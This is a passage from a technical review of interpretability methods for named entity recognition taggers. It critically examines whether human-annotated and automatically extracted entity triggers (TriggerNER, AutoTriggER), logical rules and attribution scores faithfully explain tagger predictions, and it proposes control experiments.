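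Removing the name altogether avoids that difficulty. *IRC-Bench* (2026) removes names from first-person reminiscences and tests whether models can identify the particular person, place or organisation the speaker means. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4o identified 45% of the organisations, 44% of the places and 24% of the persons. These scores do not estimate how well GPT-4o would tag entities from context, because identifying a particular entity is much harder than identifying its type. They do suggest that a model may infer from the context which company is meant and tag it as an organisation on that basis. The context would then have caused the tag, but through facts about that one company, which a general cue like "the CEO of" would not capture.

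## Cue phrases marked by people and taggers built to use them

The simplest way to find context cues is to ask people for them. In *TriggerNER*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) collected thousands of cues this way and built a tagger that looks up similar cues when it tags a new sentence. They mainly wanted to train taggers on fewer labelled sentences, and they succeeded. They also argue that the cues make the tagger interpretable, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

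### What counts as an entity trigger

Lin and colleagues call such a cue an entity trigger, a group of words, not necessarily adjacent, that helps explain how someone recognises a particular entity in the same sentence. In "Tom traveled a lot last year in Kasdfrcxzv", the words "traveled ... in" indicate that the nonsense word is a place.

Their main example is a sentence about eating at a restaurant called Rumble Fish. It has two triggers, "had ... lunch at" before the name and "where the food" after it. A word like "fantastic" does not belong in a trigger, because a reader can recognize the entity without it. Each trigger is stored as the positions of its words and the position of the entity's first word, so "had ... lunch at" becomes $\{2,5,6\}\rightarrow 7$ and "where the food" becomes $\{11,12,13\}\rightarrow 7$.

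The definition also says that a trigger should be "necessary and sufficient" for people to recognise the entity, even if a random word replaces the name. The two triggers in the restaurant sentence, "had ... lunch at" and "where the food", can't both meet this condition, because if either is sufficient, the other isn't necessary. A more realistic requirement is that each trigger is sufficient and contains no unnecessary words. This matters for testing because removing one of two sufficient cues may not change the prediction.

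### How the annotators chose their triggers

Lin and colleagues sampled 20% of the training data of CoNLL-2003 and of BC5CDR. They asked crowd workers to mark words that would help in detecting a given entity or in choosing its type. Three people annotated each entity, and the dataset keeps the intersection of their answers, which comes to 14,708 triggers:

| | Entities | Triggers | Triggers per entity | Words per trigger |
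|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 5,134 | 10,938 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| BC5CDR | 1,991 | 3,770 | 1.89 | 2.00 |

Most of these triggers are shorter than the examples suggest. The CoNLL triggers average 1.43 words, so more than half must be single words, and at most about a fifth can have three or more, as "had ... lunch at" does. They may be short partly because annotations were intersected. If one annotator marks "had ... lunch at" and the other two mark only "lunch at", the intersection leaves out "had". Lin and colleagues do not say whether they intersected whole phrases or individual words, or report how often the annotators agreed.

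The annotators saw each sentence with the entity replaced by its type. This kept their attention on the surrounding words, so the triggers they marked are context cues and contain no evidence from the name. But it also told them the type, so they didn't have to infer that an entity was a location, for example, and only had to find words that would justify calling it one.

People who already know a name's type can see an ambiguous word as decisive. Agarwal and colleagues' annotators guessed that a location followed "restaurant owners in", but the missing word was "October". Someone who knows that a location follows "in" has good reason to mark "in" as the trigger, and the procedure would not reveal that "in" also often introduces a month. A simple check would be to show new readers the sentence with the name removed and see whether they can choose the type. Without that check, the triggers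 record only which words people find plausible as reasons for a type. They don't show that a reader could have identified the type from those words, and they contain no information about any model.

Annotators marked 2.61 triggers for each miscellaneous entity in CoNLL-2003, more than for any other type in the dataset, and only 1.94 for each location. This is somewhat concerning because the miscellaneous type is such a mixture that few contexts are likely to identify it. The number of triggers people can find for a type may have little to do with how well the context determines it.

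### The Trigger Matching Network, step by step

The Trigger Matching Network, the tagger that uses these triggers, is a BiLSTM-CRF with extra components that learn from triggers and retrieve them. Lin and colleagues train it in two stages.

For the first stage, they split the data so that each training example has one sentence $x$, one entity $e$ and one trigger $t$. A BiLSTM processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for every word. The matrix $H$ contains all of these vectors, and $Z$ contains only those of the words in the trigger. The network then computes a weighted average of each:

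$$a_s=\text{softmax}(W_2\tanh(W_1H^\top)),\qquad g_s=a_sH$$

$$a_t=\text{softmax}(W_2\tanh(W_1Z^\top)),\qquad g_t=a_tZ$$

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Both averages use the same learned matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The results are one vector, $g_s$, for the sentence and one, $g_t$, for the trigger.

Two losses then train these vectors. The first comes from a classifier that has to predict the entity's type from the trigger vector alone:

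$$L_{TC}=-\sum\log P(\text{type}(e)\mid g_t)$$

This loss pushes triggers of the same type towards similar vectors. The second loss teaches the network which triggers go with which sentences. Lin and colleagues make mismatched pairs by randomly combining triggers with other sentences. With $d=\lVert g_s-g_t\rVert_2$ as the distance between the two vectors, the loss for a pair is

$$L_{SM}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 d^2 & \text{if the trigger came from the sentence}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

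The margin $m$ is the distance beyond which a mismatched pair adds nothing to the loss. If $m$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.3, for example, a true pair adds 0.045 and a mismatched pair adds 0.245. Training therefore moves true pairs together and mismatched pairs apart. The total loss of the first stage is $L_{TC}+\lambda L_{SM}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{SM}$ relative to $L_{TC}$.

The second stage trains the tagger. For a training sentence, the network averages the vectors of the triggers that people marked in it. A new sentence has no marked triggers, so the network computes $g_s$, finds the $k$ training trigger vectors closest to it, and averages those instead. Familiar cues can therefore help the network tag sentences with unfamiliar ones. In one of Lin and colleagues' illustrations, a sentence containing "head of ... team" retrieves the trigger "leader of ... group".

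The average, $\hat g_t$, then serves as a query that determines how much attention each word of the sentence gets. For word $i$ with vector $h_i$, the weight is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(v^\top\tanh(U_1h_i+U_2\hat g_t)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(v^\top\tanh(U_1h_j+U_2\hat g_t)\big)}$$

where $v$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are learned. Applying these weights to $H$ gives a second set of word vectors, $H'$. The CRF receives both sets, joined as $[H;H']$, and chooses the sequence of tags. The only objective in this stage is to get the tags right.

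This design loosens the connection between a trigger and a tag because the network retrieves triggers for a sentence, whereas people marked them for an entity. "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad" contains three names of different types, but the network has only one $g_s$ to look up triggers and one averaged query for all three names. So even if the query matters, it is unclear which retrieved trigger belongs to which tag. *Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition Based on Multi-hop Dependency Trigger* (2021), a later variant, takes its triggers from the sentence's grammatical structure but still matches them to whole sentences. It also assumes that each sentence contains an entity and a trigger pattern.

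Second, the trigger vectors can contain information about the name as well as its context, because the BiLSTM processes the full sentence before the network picks out the trigger's words. In "had lunch at Rumble Fish", the right-to-left half reads "Rumble Fish" before it reaches "at", so the vector for "at" can reflect the name. The type classifier can use that information. A new sentence might therefore retrieve a trigger because the two sentences contain similar names, even if their cue phrases have little in common.

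### How much labelling the triggers save

Lin and colleagues compared the Trigger Matching Network with an ordinary BiLSTM-CRF that used the same word vectors and settings. They varied how much of the training data each received. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Share of training sentences | CoNLL-2003, ordinary | CoNLL-2003, with triggers | BC5CDR, ordinary | BC5CDR, with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
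| 10% | 76.83 | 83.53 | 64.32 | 70.71 |
| 20% | 81.30 | 86.01 | 69.92 | 73.97 |
| 40% | 84.18 | – | 72.71 | – |
| 50% | 84.27 | – | 73.71 | – |
| 70% | 86.08 | – | 76.12 | – |

On CoNLL-2003, training on 20% of the sentences with triggers works about as well as training on 70% without them. On BC5CDR, 20% with triggers matches only about 50% without. The BC5CDR scores are also less reliable, because the precision and recall listed for the ordinary tagger at 70% (81.16 and 75.29) would give an F1 of 78.1, not the listed 76.12.

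Lin and colleagues estimate from an offline simulation that annotators take 1.5 to 2 times as long to mark triggers and entities as to mark entities alone. If it takes twice as long, the fair comparison is between 20% of the sentences with triggers and 40% without, and the tagger trained with triggers still scores 1.8 points higher on CoNLL-2003 and 1.3 higher on BC5CDR. They also tried self-training, in which the tagger labels new sentences and learns from its most confident predictions. This raised the scores with 20% of the sentences to 86.5 on CoNLL-2003 and 74.52 on BC5CDR.

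On BC5CDR, much of the improvement is in recall. With 10% of the sentences, recall rises from 60.4 to 69.6, while precision rises only from 68.8 to 71.9. This is consistent with training on triggers helping the tagger find names absent from its training data, although Lin and colleagues did not score unseen entities separately.

These gains are good evidence that the annotations taught the network something useful, but not that it uses the retrieved triggers when it tags a sentence. The first stage trains the same BiLSTM that later produces $H$, so the type classification and the matching may have just improved the ordinary word vectors. Training a CRF on $H$ alone after completing the first stage would test this. If F1 on CoNLL-2003 stayed near 86, the triggers would have been valuable as training data but unnecessary for tagging. Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

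### Why the tagger can bypass its triggers

Lin and colleagues base their case for interpretability on two examples, shown as heat maps of the attention weights. In a biomedical sentence, "once daily" matches "per day", which annotators had marked as a trigger for a chemical. In a news sentence, "was quoted as saying" matches the trigger "said it". They conclude that the network can offer a "reasonable interpretation", which other neural taggers lack.

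The matches are sensible, and they do suggest that the network has learned to connect phrases with similar meanings. But "reasonable" is a judgement of plausibility. Two chosen sentences can't show how often the matches are this good, and in neither case did Lin and colleagues change a trigger to find out whether the tag would change. (Whether attention weights can explain predictions at all is a wider dispute.)

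The design itself gives a reason for doubt, because the CRF always receives the ordinary vectors in $H$. They contain the name and its context, and an ordinary BiLSTM-CRF tags well with nothing else. Lin and colleagues describe $H'$ as a sequence of word representations, which suggests that word $i$'s second vector is its first one multiplied by its attention weight, or $h'_i=\alpha_ih_i$. If a linear layer with weights $p_a$ and $q_a$ for tag $a$ feeds the CRF, then, apart from any constant, the tag's score on word $i$ is

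$$E_i(a)=p_a^\top h_i+q_a^\top h'_i=(p_a+\alpha_iq_a)^\top h_i$$

The retrieved triggers affect this score only through $\alpha_i$, so they have almost no effect on the tags if training leaves $q_a$ close to zero. The effect may be small even if $q_a$ is as large as $p_a$, because the weights in a sentence sum to 1 and so average only 0.05 over 20 words. Training would have to make $q_a$ large for the triggers to matter much, and the second-stage objective doesn't specifically reward that.

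The trigger vector never reaches the CRF. Finding a location trigger can affect the CRF's input only by changing how much weight the network gives to the sentence's own words. This is a much weaker role than the phrase "explained by its trigger" suggests.

Image researchers have met the same problem. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whiskers or a tail, and then uses them to predict the answer, such as "cat". The concepts limit its accuracy, so some designs add a second route for other information. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls these concept sidechannel models. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a side channel can lead a model to ignore its concepts, in which case changing them has no effect on the answer. The ordinary vectors $H$ are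 this kind of side channel, and the retrieved triggers correspond to the concepts.

A partial remedy would be to switch off $H$ at random while training the Trigger Matching Network, which would force the tagger to use $H'$. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, more dropout, which means randomly switching off part of a network during training, made the model rely more on its concepts. But $H'$ also contains the vectors of the name, with different weights, so the tagger could still recognise "Baghdad" from its spelling.

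Closing the bypass completely would mean giving the CRF only context, a restriction that lowered the F1 of Agarwal and colleagues' BiLSTM by about a third on CoNLL-2003. If a tagger needs the name to be accurate, the name can decide the tag, so researchers have to measure how much the triggers contribute.

### A test of whether the triggers matter

The most direct test is to give the tagger the wrong triggers. The experimenter first runs the tagger on a sentence in which every entity is a person and records the tags and their probabilities. The experimenter then replaces the $k$ retrieved triggers with triggers that annotators marked for locations, keeping the sentence, the word vectors in $H$ and all of the network's parameters the same. Running the tagger again shows how many names change their tag and how far the probabilities of the other tags move.

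The test should separately count the person names that become locations, because a mismatched query might disturb the tagger in many ways. If persons turn into locations when the triggers do, the tagger is following the trigger's type. The test also needs a control that replaces the retrieved triggers with other person triggers at a similar distance from the sentence vector. If location triggers and substitute person triggers each changed 3% of the tags, the tagger would be slightly sensitive to the query but not to the trigger's type. If location triggers changed 30% and the substitutes 3%, the type would clearly matter.

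The results should be reported separately for familiar names and unseen entities. Triggers may have no effect on how a tagger labels "Baghdad" but a large effect on how it labels "Kasdfrcxzv", and CoNLL-2003 has enough familiar names that an overall average would hide such an effect.

This test has an advantage over masking words because every substitute vector comes from the table of triggers the tagger was trained with. The inputs are still somewhat unusual, since in training the query always came from the sentence's own triggers. Lin and colleagues released their code and the trigger annotations for both datasets, so anyone could run the test.

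A positive result would show only that the tagger depends on the retrieved vectors. It would not show that "once daily" in the test sentence was the reason for the tag, because the swap leaves that phrase unchanged and the retrieved vectors may contain information about the names in the sentences they came from. One could address this by recomputing the trigger vectors with those names masked and, separately, replacing "once daily" in the test sentence with a phrase that doesn't suggest a chemical.

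### Rules as explanations

A logical rule can state a context cue more precisely than a vector can. *Weakly Supervised Named Entity Tagging with Learnable Logical Rules* (2021) learned rules for BC5CDR, including one that labels a phrase as a disease if "a patient with" comes right before it and "and" comes right after. Another labels a phrase as a chemical if "protective effect of" precedes it. A rule that assigns a label by itself is a completely faithful explanation of that label, because the label depends on nothing else. If a neural network assigns the label, the rule is a hypothesis about the network and needs testing.

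The same work includes a user study with 100 entities that the rules had labelled. Two annotators without specialist knowledge judged that rules could explain 81% and 87% of the predictions, while a biologist accepted only 70%. The study asked whether the rules made sense to people, so it measured plausibility.

Other researchers have tried to extract the reasoning of recurrent taggers in logical form. In *BTPK-based learning*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) adapted a logic of "public announcements", in which a later event settles an earlier choice, so that a later word settles the label of an earlier one. One of their Chinese sentences calls "Telling the death" a good story and later mentions downloading free novels. The method attributes the book label on "Telling the death" to the word "novels". It finds such words using attention weights between the sentence's words and provisional labels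 from another tagger.

To test these explanations, they set the encodings of the two most influential words in each sentence of a restaurant-query dataset to zero, and accuracy fell substantially in every setting. This is more than Lin and colleagues did, but the result is hard to interpret because they report no comparison with zeroing two random words, which would also lower accuracy. Their published procedure also does not exclude the words of the name, so some of the fall may come from losing evidence in the name itself. The method has the same bypass as the Trigger Matching Network, since its final layer receives the recurrent network's ordinary states along with the announcements.

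Four of the same researchers helped develop knowledge-aware deep logic learning (KDL). Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable named entity recognition via integrating logical rule learning*, combine a bidirectional recurrent network with learned logical rules and knowledge about the labels. On the GEVIA dataset, KDL improved on recent interpretable taggers by 1.15% to 3.57% in macro F1, which gives every entity type equal weight. Chen, Yuan and colleagues use case studies based on causal reasoning to argue that KDL's explanations are consistent with the network's decision logic.

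A rule may be consistent with the network in that it predicts the same tags, or in that it names the condition those tags depend on. In ordinary medical text, the phrase after "a patient with" is usually the name of a disease. A rule about "a patient with" could therefore agree with the network on nearly every sentence even if the network used only the names. Causal reasoning is the right way to tell these possibilities apart, but a few cases can't show how often an explanation holds. Stronger evidence would be the share of all predictions, including wrong ones, that change when the rule's condition no longer holds but the name stays the same.

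KDL's developers also ran an experiment with people on how the method helps users. Such an experiment can show that explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation illustrates.

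## Finding cue phrases by removing them from the sentence

Another way to find context cues is to remove phrases from a sentence and measure how much a tagger's output changes. Lee, Selvam and colleagues (2021) used this method in *AutoTriggER* to extract entity triggers without annotators, then trained new taggers on them. In most of their comparisons, extracted triggers led to slightly higher F1 than human ones. They suggest that human triggers help less because such triggers do not mimic "what the model thinks", and an earlier draft by Lee and colleagues calls the extracted triggers a "faithful explanation". The extraction provides some evidence about what a model depends on, but the higher F1 is almost no evidence that the triggers are faithful.

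### Choosing the candidates

The method starts from a sentence with labelled entities. In Lee and colleagues' example, "Cary Moon" is labelled as a person in a sentence that begins "My preferred candidate is Cary Moon" and ends "but she won't be the next mayor of Seattle". A parser divides the sentence into nested grammatical phrases. The method discards any phrase that contains the name, such as "is Cary Moon", so the name can't become its own trigger. The remaining phrases are the candidate triggers, and they include "my preferred candidate", "the next mayor", "of Seattle" and "the next mayor of Seattle".

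Using only complete phrases avoids fragments like "be the next", but it often excludes the words that attach most directly to a name, which include some of the best cues. In "The CEO of Acme resigned", the parser groups "of" with "Acme", so the method can extract at most "the CEO". In "She flew to Baghdad", every phrase that contains "flew" or "to" also contains "Baghdad", so the method can't extract either word as a cue.

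The method also cannot find split cues, because every candidate is an unbroken run of words. Both limits exclude the human trigger "had ... lunch at", since it has a gap and its last word belongs to the same phrase as the restaurant's name.

### Scoring a phrase

Lee and colleagues first train a classifier on the labelled data. It consists of a BERT or RoBERTa encoder and a layer that tags each word separately. For a sentence $x$ and an entity $e$ of $|e|$ words, the entity's score is the average probability of the labelled tags $y_j$ on its words:

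$$s(x,e)=\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{j\in e}P(y_j\mid x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives B-PER a probability of 0.90 on "Cary" and I-PER a probability of 0.80 on "Moon". (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.) The score is then 0.85.

The next step is occlusion, which means hiding a phrase and recording the change in the output. The method replaces phrase $p$ with padding, a filler symbol that normally only makes sentences equal in length. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the sentence with $p$ padded out, the importance of $p$ is

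$$\phi(p,x,e)=s(x,e)-s(x_{\setminus p},e)$$

If replacing "the next mayor" with padding lowers the two probabilities to 0.84 and 0.62, the score falls to 0.73 and the phrase's importance is 0.12.

This number depends on the words around the phrase. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a sentiment classifier. Removing "interesting" from "not interesting" makes the text less negative, so plain occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word. Their solution, called sampling and occlusion, is to repeat the measurement with different neighbouring words and average the results. A language model proposes the replacements. If $S$ is the set of replacements and $x^c$ is the sentence with replacement $c$, the importance becomes

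$$\phi(p,x,e)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\big[s(x^c,e)-s(x^c_{\setminus p},e)\big]$$

Jin and colleagues used 20 replacements for each phrase. In Lee and colleagues' example, one replacement changes "won't be" to "will be" and "of Seattle" to "of LA". With only three replacements, two of them made up, the calculation for "the next mayor" might look like this:

| Text around the phrase | Score with the phrase | Score without it | Difference |
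|---|---|---|---|
| "will be ... of LA" | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| "would be ... of Boston" | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| "has met ... of Denver" | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The phrase's importance is the average difference, 0.08. The method scores every candidate this way and keeps the $k$ phrases with the highest importance. Lee and colleagues mostly use $k=2$, which worked best in a test on BC5CDR. For "Cary Moon", the two triggers are "my preferred candidate" and "the next mayor".

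### What a high score shows

One clear advantage of extracted triggers over human ones is that they depend on a model's behaviour. If a phrase has an importance of 0.08, replacing it with padding lowered the classifier's probability for the labelled tags by 0.08 on average. This average does not measure how far the phrase explains a particular tag.

Because the average is taken over altered versions of the sentence, it can be high for a phrase that the classifier often uses but did not need in the original. Suppose that removing "the next mayor" from the original sentence changes nothing because "she" still indicates a person. If some of the replacements change "she" to another word, the phrase may matter in those versions and receive a high average. Jin and colleagues accept this consequence and classify their method as a form of global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour,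 but argue that it is still useful for individual predictions.

Their evidence that the method works is also indirect. They compared the method's word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier, and its phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings. For BERT on film reviews, sampling raised the correlation with the linear weights from 0.22 to 0.63. On TACRED, which is closer to NER because it covers relations between entities, sampling raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.80. Agreement with a different model or with people doesn't show that the scores are faithful to BERT.

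Lee and colleagues' version also scores the labelled tag, which may not be the tag the classifier predicted. Suppose "Philadelphia" in "Philadelphia beat Boston" is labelled organisation, but the classifier gives organisation 0.3 and location 0.7. The method searches for phrases whose removal lowers the 0.3. It might return "beat Boston", which is evidence for organisation and does not explain why the classifier predicted location. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging explanations by the correct answers applies here. The problem is probably rare, because the classifier was trained on these sentences and should get most of them right. Scoring the predicted tag instead would be an easy fix.

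A more serious problem is that the classifier was trained on the same sentences. It may have learned many of the names so well that removing context hardly affects their scores, and occlusion can miss a cue whenever the name alone is enough for the prediction. Yet the method always selects the top $k$ phrases, so an entity gets two triggers even if removing its best candidate lowers the score by only 0.001. Lee and colleagues do not report how large the drops were, so it is unclear how many of their triggers had any real influence on the classifier. Requiring a minimum drop in score would help, as would extracting triggers only from sentences held out of the classifier's training.

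The method doesn't adjust for length either. Removing "the next mayor of Seattle" also removes "the next mayor", so the longer phrase will often score higher even if "of Seattle" contributes little.

### The Trigger Interpolation Network

The tagger that learns from the extracted triggers is a separate model, the Trigger Interpolation Network. In training, it encodes two damaged copies of each sentence with the same encoder $F$. One copy, $x_{-e}$, has the name masked, and the other, $x_{-t}$, has the triggers masked. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with "Paris is the leader of the class", in which Paris is a person. If the trigger is "the leader", the copies are "___ is the leader of the class" and "Paris is ___ of the class". The network then mixes the two encodings word by word:

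$$h=F(x_{-e}),\qquad h'=F(x_{-t}),\qquad \tilde h=\lambda h+(1-\lambda)h'$$

A CRF chooses the tags from $\tilde h$. With $\lambda=0.5$, which gave the best results on BC5CDR, the two copies have equal weight. The first copy is meant to make the network learn from the context, and the second is meant to make it learn from the name.

The network tags a new sentence without triggers or masks. It encodes the intact sentence once and passes the result to the CRF. This keeps tagging fast, but the network does not produce an explanation for any of its tags. The triggers describe the earlier classifier's behaviour on the training sentences. The final tagger has different parameters, learned from different inputs, and may depend on different words. Agarwal and colleagues' oracle results showed that two taggers can have little in common even where both use only context. To explain the final tagger,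 one could apply sampling and occlusion to it directly, but Lee and colleagues do not do this.

### Human and extracted triggers compared

To compare the two kinds of trigger, Lee and colleagues used the sentences that crowd workers had annotated for *TriggerNER*, which make up 20% of the training data. They extracted triggers from the same sentences and trained the same networks on each set. These are the F1 scores for the smallest and largest training sets:

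| Network and share of training data | CoNLL-2003, human | CoNLL-2003, extracted | BC5CDR, human | BC5CDR, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger Interpolation Network, RoBERTa, 5% | 84.72 | 85.71 | 75.79 | 76.92 |
| Trigger Interpolation Network, RoBERTa, 20% | 89.68 | 90.21 | 83.88 | 84.17 |
| Trigger Interpolation Network, BERT, 5% | 78.17 | 78.56 | 66.20 | 66.50 |
| Trigger Interpolation Network, BERT, 20% | 84.88 | 85.58 | 75.97 | 76.58 |
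| Trigger Matching Network (BiLSTM), 5% | 56.39 | 57.95 | 26.96 | 24.70 |
| Trigger Matching Network (BiLSTM), 20% | 71.11 | 74.43 | 56.28 | 54.91 |

In the Trigger Interpolation Network, extracted triggers score higher than human ones in every comparison, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Differences this small could partly reflect chance, since the table gives only one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs. But because the direction is consistent, extracted triggers are probably at least as good as human ones for training this network, which is useful because they require no annotation time.

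With the BiLSTM, the order reverses on BC5CDR, where human triggers do better than extracted ones at all four training sizes that Lee and colleagues tried. This reversal deserves little weight, because in their main experiments the same network with extracted triggers scored 74.70 on 20% of BC5CDR, about 20 points more than in this comparison and close to Lin and colleagues' original score with human triggers. Lee and colleagues do not explain why the scores differ between their two sets of experiments.

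The main experiments, unlike the table, test whether triggers help at all. They compare the Trigger Interpolation Network with ordinary taggers that use the same encoders. With RoBERTa and all the training data, triggers raised F1 from 87.80 to 88.09 on BC5CDR, from 93.09 to 93.24 on CoNLL-2003, and from 76.37 to 76.98 on JNLPBA, a biomedical dataset of proteins, DNA, RNA and cells. These gains average 0.35, less than the "nearly 0.5" in the abstract of Lee and colleagues' 2023 version. The gains are much larger when labelled data is scarce. With only 50 training sentences from CoNLL-2003, F1 was more than 50% higher than the ordinary tagger's.

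With BERT on CoNLL-2003, triggers lowered F1 at every training size, and on the full data it fell from 91.48 to 90.75. The drop was largest for the miscellaneous type, whose F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.79 as its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.75 and its recall rose from 0.82 to 0.84. This may be because few contexts identify such a mixed type, but the method selects two triggers regardless. The network may then learn to predict miscellaneous entities wherever similar phrases occur.

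This loss is a problem for using F1 to measure faithfulness, because the same extraction procedure with a BERT classifier raised F1 on BC5CDR from 85.02 to 85.74. The triggers would then count as faithful in biomedical abstracts and unfaithful in news, although nobody had compared the triggers with the classifier's behaviour in either.

### Other reasons for a higher F1

Masking might help regardless of which words it hides, because it could act as regularisation, which is any change to training that stops a model from fitting its examples too closely. Regularisation can raise test scores without teaching the model anything about cues. According to the earlier draft, the interpolation step comes from mixup, a technique that creates additional training examples by blending random pairs of existing ones and doesn't need explanations.

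Research on answering questions about images shows that such gains can be misleading. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied two methods that train a network to base its answers on image regions that people had marked as relevant. One of these methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% on a test set whose answer frequencies differ from those in training. Accuracy was almost the same when the method used regions that people had considered irrelevant (48.0%) or random regions (48.1%). The networks trained on human cues depended on relevant regions somewhat more often, but this had no visible effect on accuracy.

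The mechanism may differ in NER. Shrestha and colleagues found that the methods worked by making the network forget common answers from training, and that they lowered accuracy when the test set had similar answer frequencies. Lee and colleagues got gains on ordinary test sets, but their results still need the same kind of check, as do those in *TriggerNER*. In work on generated explanations, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) also used such a check, training models on shuffled explanations to see whether their content mattered.

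Some of the gain could come from masking the names rather than from the triggers. Ghaddar and colleagues improved BERT's use of context by masking names in training, without using triggers. The Trigger Interpolation Network masks the name in one of its two copies of every sentence, so it may get the same benefit.

In the 2023 version, Lee and colleagues also report that their method can generalise to unseen entities, where context ought to matter most, but this may be due to the form of the names rather than the context. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) replaced names with random strings and found that performance fell more on unseen entities than on familiar ones. Taggers evidently recognise many unseen names by their form, such as a typical surname ending. The trigger-masked copy leaves the name visible and hides the best context, so training on it could teach the tagger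 to rely on form. Testing the final tagger with unseen names replaced by random strings would show which explanation is right.

Trigger length may also confound the comparison with human triggers. Most human triggers in CoNLL-2003 are single words, while extracted triggers are whole phrases like "the next mayor". If extracted triggers are longer on average, the network that uses them trains with more of each sentence hidden, and the extra F1 could come from this heavier masking.

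Triggers can also be useful when no model helped choose them. *Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition Based on Multi-hop Dependency Trigger* uses a parser to select words that are one or two grammatical links from the name, such as "born" for "Alice" in "Alice was born in Beijing". In a network similar to the Trigger Matching Network, with 20% of the training data, these triggers gave an F1 of 76.44 on BC5CDR, compared with 73.97 for human triggers, and 84.53 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 86.01. Part of the gain on BC5CDR came from a change to the network, but F1 was still 75.08 without it. The parser selected the triggers from grammar alone, so a match with some model's reasoning cannot explain why they helped.

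Lee and colleagues' own experiment with human feedback, though small, also suggests that good triggers help because they contain real information about entity types. They extracted five triggers for each entity, and one of them judged which were relevant. Training on the approved triggers gave better F1 on BC5CDR than training on unfiltered ones, except with the smallest set, which had 50 sentences. All the judge knew about the phrases' influence on the classifier was that all five had scored well, so rejecting the irrelevant ones made the triggers more plausible but not more faithful. If triggers were useful because they matched the model, there would be no reason to expect this filter to help.

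Training a tagger on a faithful trigger could even harm it. If a classifier depends on the digits in a sports result to tag team names, a faithful method should extract those digits. A second tagger trained to depend on them would do worse on any text without sports results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that, in other tasks, using the words people mark as reasons for a label in training did not reliably improve classifiers, even when those words alone were enough for the model's prediction.

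### The missing control

AutoTriggER most needs a comparison with random phrases of equal length. For each entity, the experimenter would replace the extracted triggers with randomly chosen phrases from the same parse tree, matching them in number and length, and leave the rest of the Trigger Interpolation Network unchanged. Several training runs would be necessary because the differences are often below one point. A second version could use the lowest-scoring phrases, which correspond to the irrelevant regions in Shrestha and colleagues' experiment.

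Lee and colleagues come close to this in an experiment that compares ways of choosing candidate phrases. Besides their usual parse-tree phrases, they tried $k$ random runs of $n$ words, which they call random selection, and candidates based on grammatical links between words. The parse-tree phrases worked best when they trained on 20% of CoNLL-2003 and BC5CDR, which is some evidence against the idea that masking any words would work equally well.

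But the experiment was designed to compare ways of generating candidates, and it leaves the value of the scores unclear. Lee and colleagues do not give $n$, so the random runs may be shorter or longer than the phrases they replace. They also do not say whether they scored the random runs and chose among them, or used them all as triggers. Random runs can start or end in the middle of a phrase, so they may do worse simply because they are fragments. Lee and colleagues report the results only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

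If random phrases from the parse tree worked as well as the extracted ones, the scoring would add nothing to training. If the extracted phrases worked better, the scoring would be finding informative text, and there would be a stronger case for AutoTriggER as a training method. But "the next mayor" may still help a second tagger, because mayors are people, even if the first classifier didn't need the phrase to recognise Cary Moon.

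## Scoring single words with gradients, Shapley values and attention

Lee and colleagues scored phrases by removing them, whereas most explanation tools give an attribution score to every word in the sentence, including those in the name. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 practitioners mentioned SHAP and 7 mentioned LIME, more than any other method.

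These tools explain one number at a time, but a tagger computes a number for every tag on every word, so someone has to choose which one to explain. The choice can change the explanation. Let $f(x)$ be the chosen number for sentence $x$, such as the probability of an organisation tag on "Acme" in "The CEO of Acme resigned".

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of $f$ with respect to a word's vector measures how fast $f$ changes when the vector changes slightly. When the tagger is already confident, small changes hardly affect the probability, so the gradient can make an important word look irrelevant. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that the gradient can even be zero where a larger change to the word would alter the output.

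Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from a baseline $b$, an input meant to carry no information, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real sentence. If $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th number in the vector of word $i$, the word's score is

$$\text{IG}_i=\sum_j (x_{ij}-b_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

The path is a straight line, and programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at points along it. The scores of all the words sum to $f(x)-f(b)$. If the organisation probability is 0.97 for the sentence and 0.05 for the baseline, the scores sum to 0.92.

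The scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list an all-zero vector, the average input and samples from the training data as common choices, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the vector of the end-of-text token. None of these is necessarily neutral for a tagger. Agarwal and colleagues' BERT marked many ordinary words as entities when they were masked, so a baseline made of masks might already have a high probability for an entity tag, which would leave a smaller increase to divide among the real words. The straight line from the baseline to the input also passes through vectors that belong to no word, so part of every score comes from inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

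### LIME and SHAP

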